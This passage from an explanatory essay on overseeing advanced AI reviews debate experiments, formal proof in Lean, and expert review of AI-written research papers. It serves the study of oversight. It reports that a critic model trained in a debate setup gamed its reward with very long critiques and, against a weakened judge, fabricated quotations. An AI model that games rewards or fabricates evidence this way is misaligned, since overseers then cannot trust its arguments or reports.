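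*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of early experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

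Two newer studies with human judges are more encouraging. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for experiments that used two-choice questions about obscure scientific and technological developments. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time and the wrong answer the rest of the time.

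| Study | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Relying on one AI system's advice is risky. In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued against a judge who had been right, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time. Judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates. Among judges with mainstream views about COVID-19, this happened in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

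But debate still left judges wrong 30% of the time in one study and 42% in the other. The percentages in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment are consistent with a group of 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% accuracy is better than chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. AI judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

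Kenton and colleagues tested debate as a way to train models and made progress on errors that come from training for approval. They added a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy no longer collapsed as training went on. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of new problems with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when they rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

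But the critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic regularly made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. A judge in that position has to check whether the quotations are real before considering the argument, much as the judge in *Mata* did.

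Debate may also fit safety assessments badly. Irving, who helped invent debate, co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. The paper points out that debate breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps, so a judge can settle the whole dispute by examining one of them. A safety assessment combines many uncertain results that may all be wrong for the same reason, and existing forms of debate have no good way to combine them. The debaters may also share a mistake. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides, as did Kenton and colleagues. If both debaters accept the theory behind all ten papers, neither has a reason to question it.

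Judges may also struggle to evaluate more capable systems. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a debate could grow too long for a person to follow, or depend on reasoning a person cannot assess. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which every oversight method tested worked less often as the system under oversight became stronger, though debate held up better than the others.

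### Formal proof

In mathematics, the tools are much stronger. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in checker that tests whether each step follows from the ones before. Bowkis and colleagues mention convincing but false proofs among the errors of current models. Lean rejects such proofs unless its checker has a bug.

A reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A theorem that involves subtraction may therefore mean something different from what it seems to mean. But reading a statement closely is usually far easier than verifying a long proof, so this tool leaves people with a kind of checking they are much better at.

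Formal proof works only for claims that can be stated precisely, and there is no agreed way to state "this system is not scheming" as a theorem. A company might prove that part of its monitoring software always behaves as specified, which would be useful. But its researchers would still have to judge whether the specification covers the ways a system could cause harm, and people find that kind of judgement hard to check.

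### Experts who rejected AI-produced research

People with enough knowledge and motivation can still find serious faults in AI research without such tools. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of access to Anthropic's models, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

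The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and were confident in their verdicts. They objected mainly to faults that no lookup would expose. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. These rejections contradict the Futurium essay's claim that no human review can see through confident AI output.

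AI critics had noticed many of the same faults. An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The human experts did better mainly because they knew which faults mattered.

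The reviews of these two papers are only weak evidence about more capable systems. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, which were poor throughout and too hard to read. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results. Nobody planted errors in the papers or counted the errors that the reviewers missed.

Rejecting a paper is also easier than approving a safety assessment, because one serious fault is enough to reject a paper, while approving an assessment requires confidence that no serious fault remains. The paper reviewers had also spent months on the same questions, so they could compare the agents' answers with their own. If AI agents do most of the safety research, fewer people will have done that work before they review an assessment.
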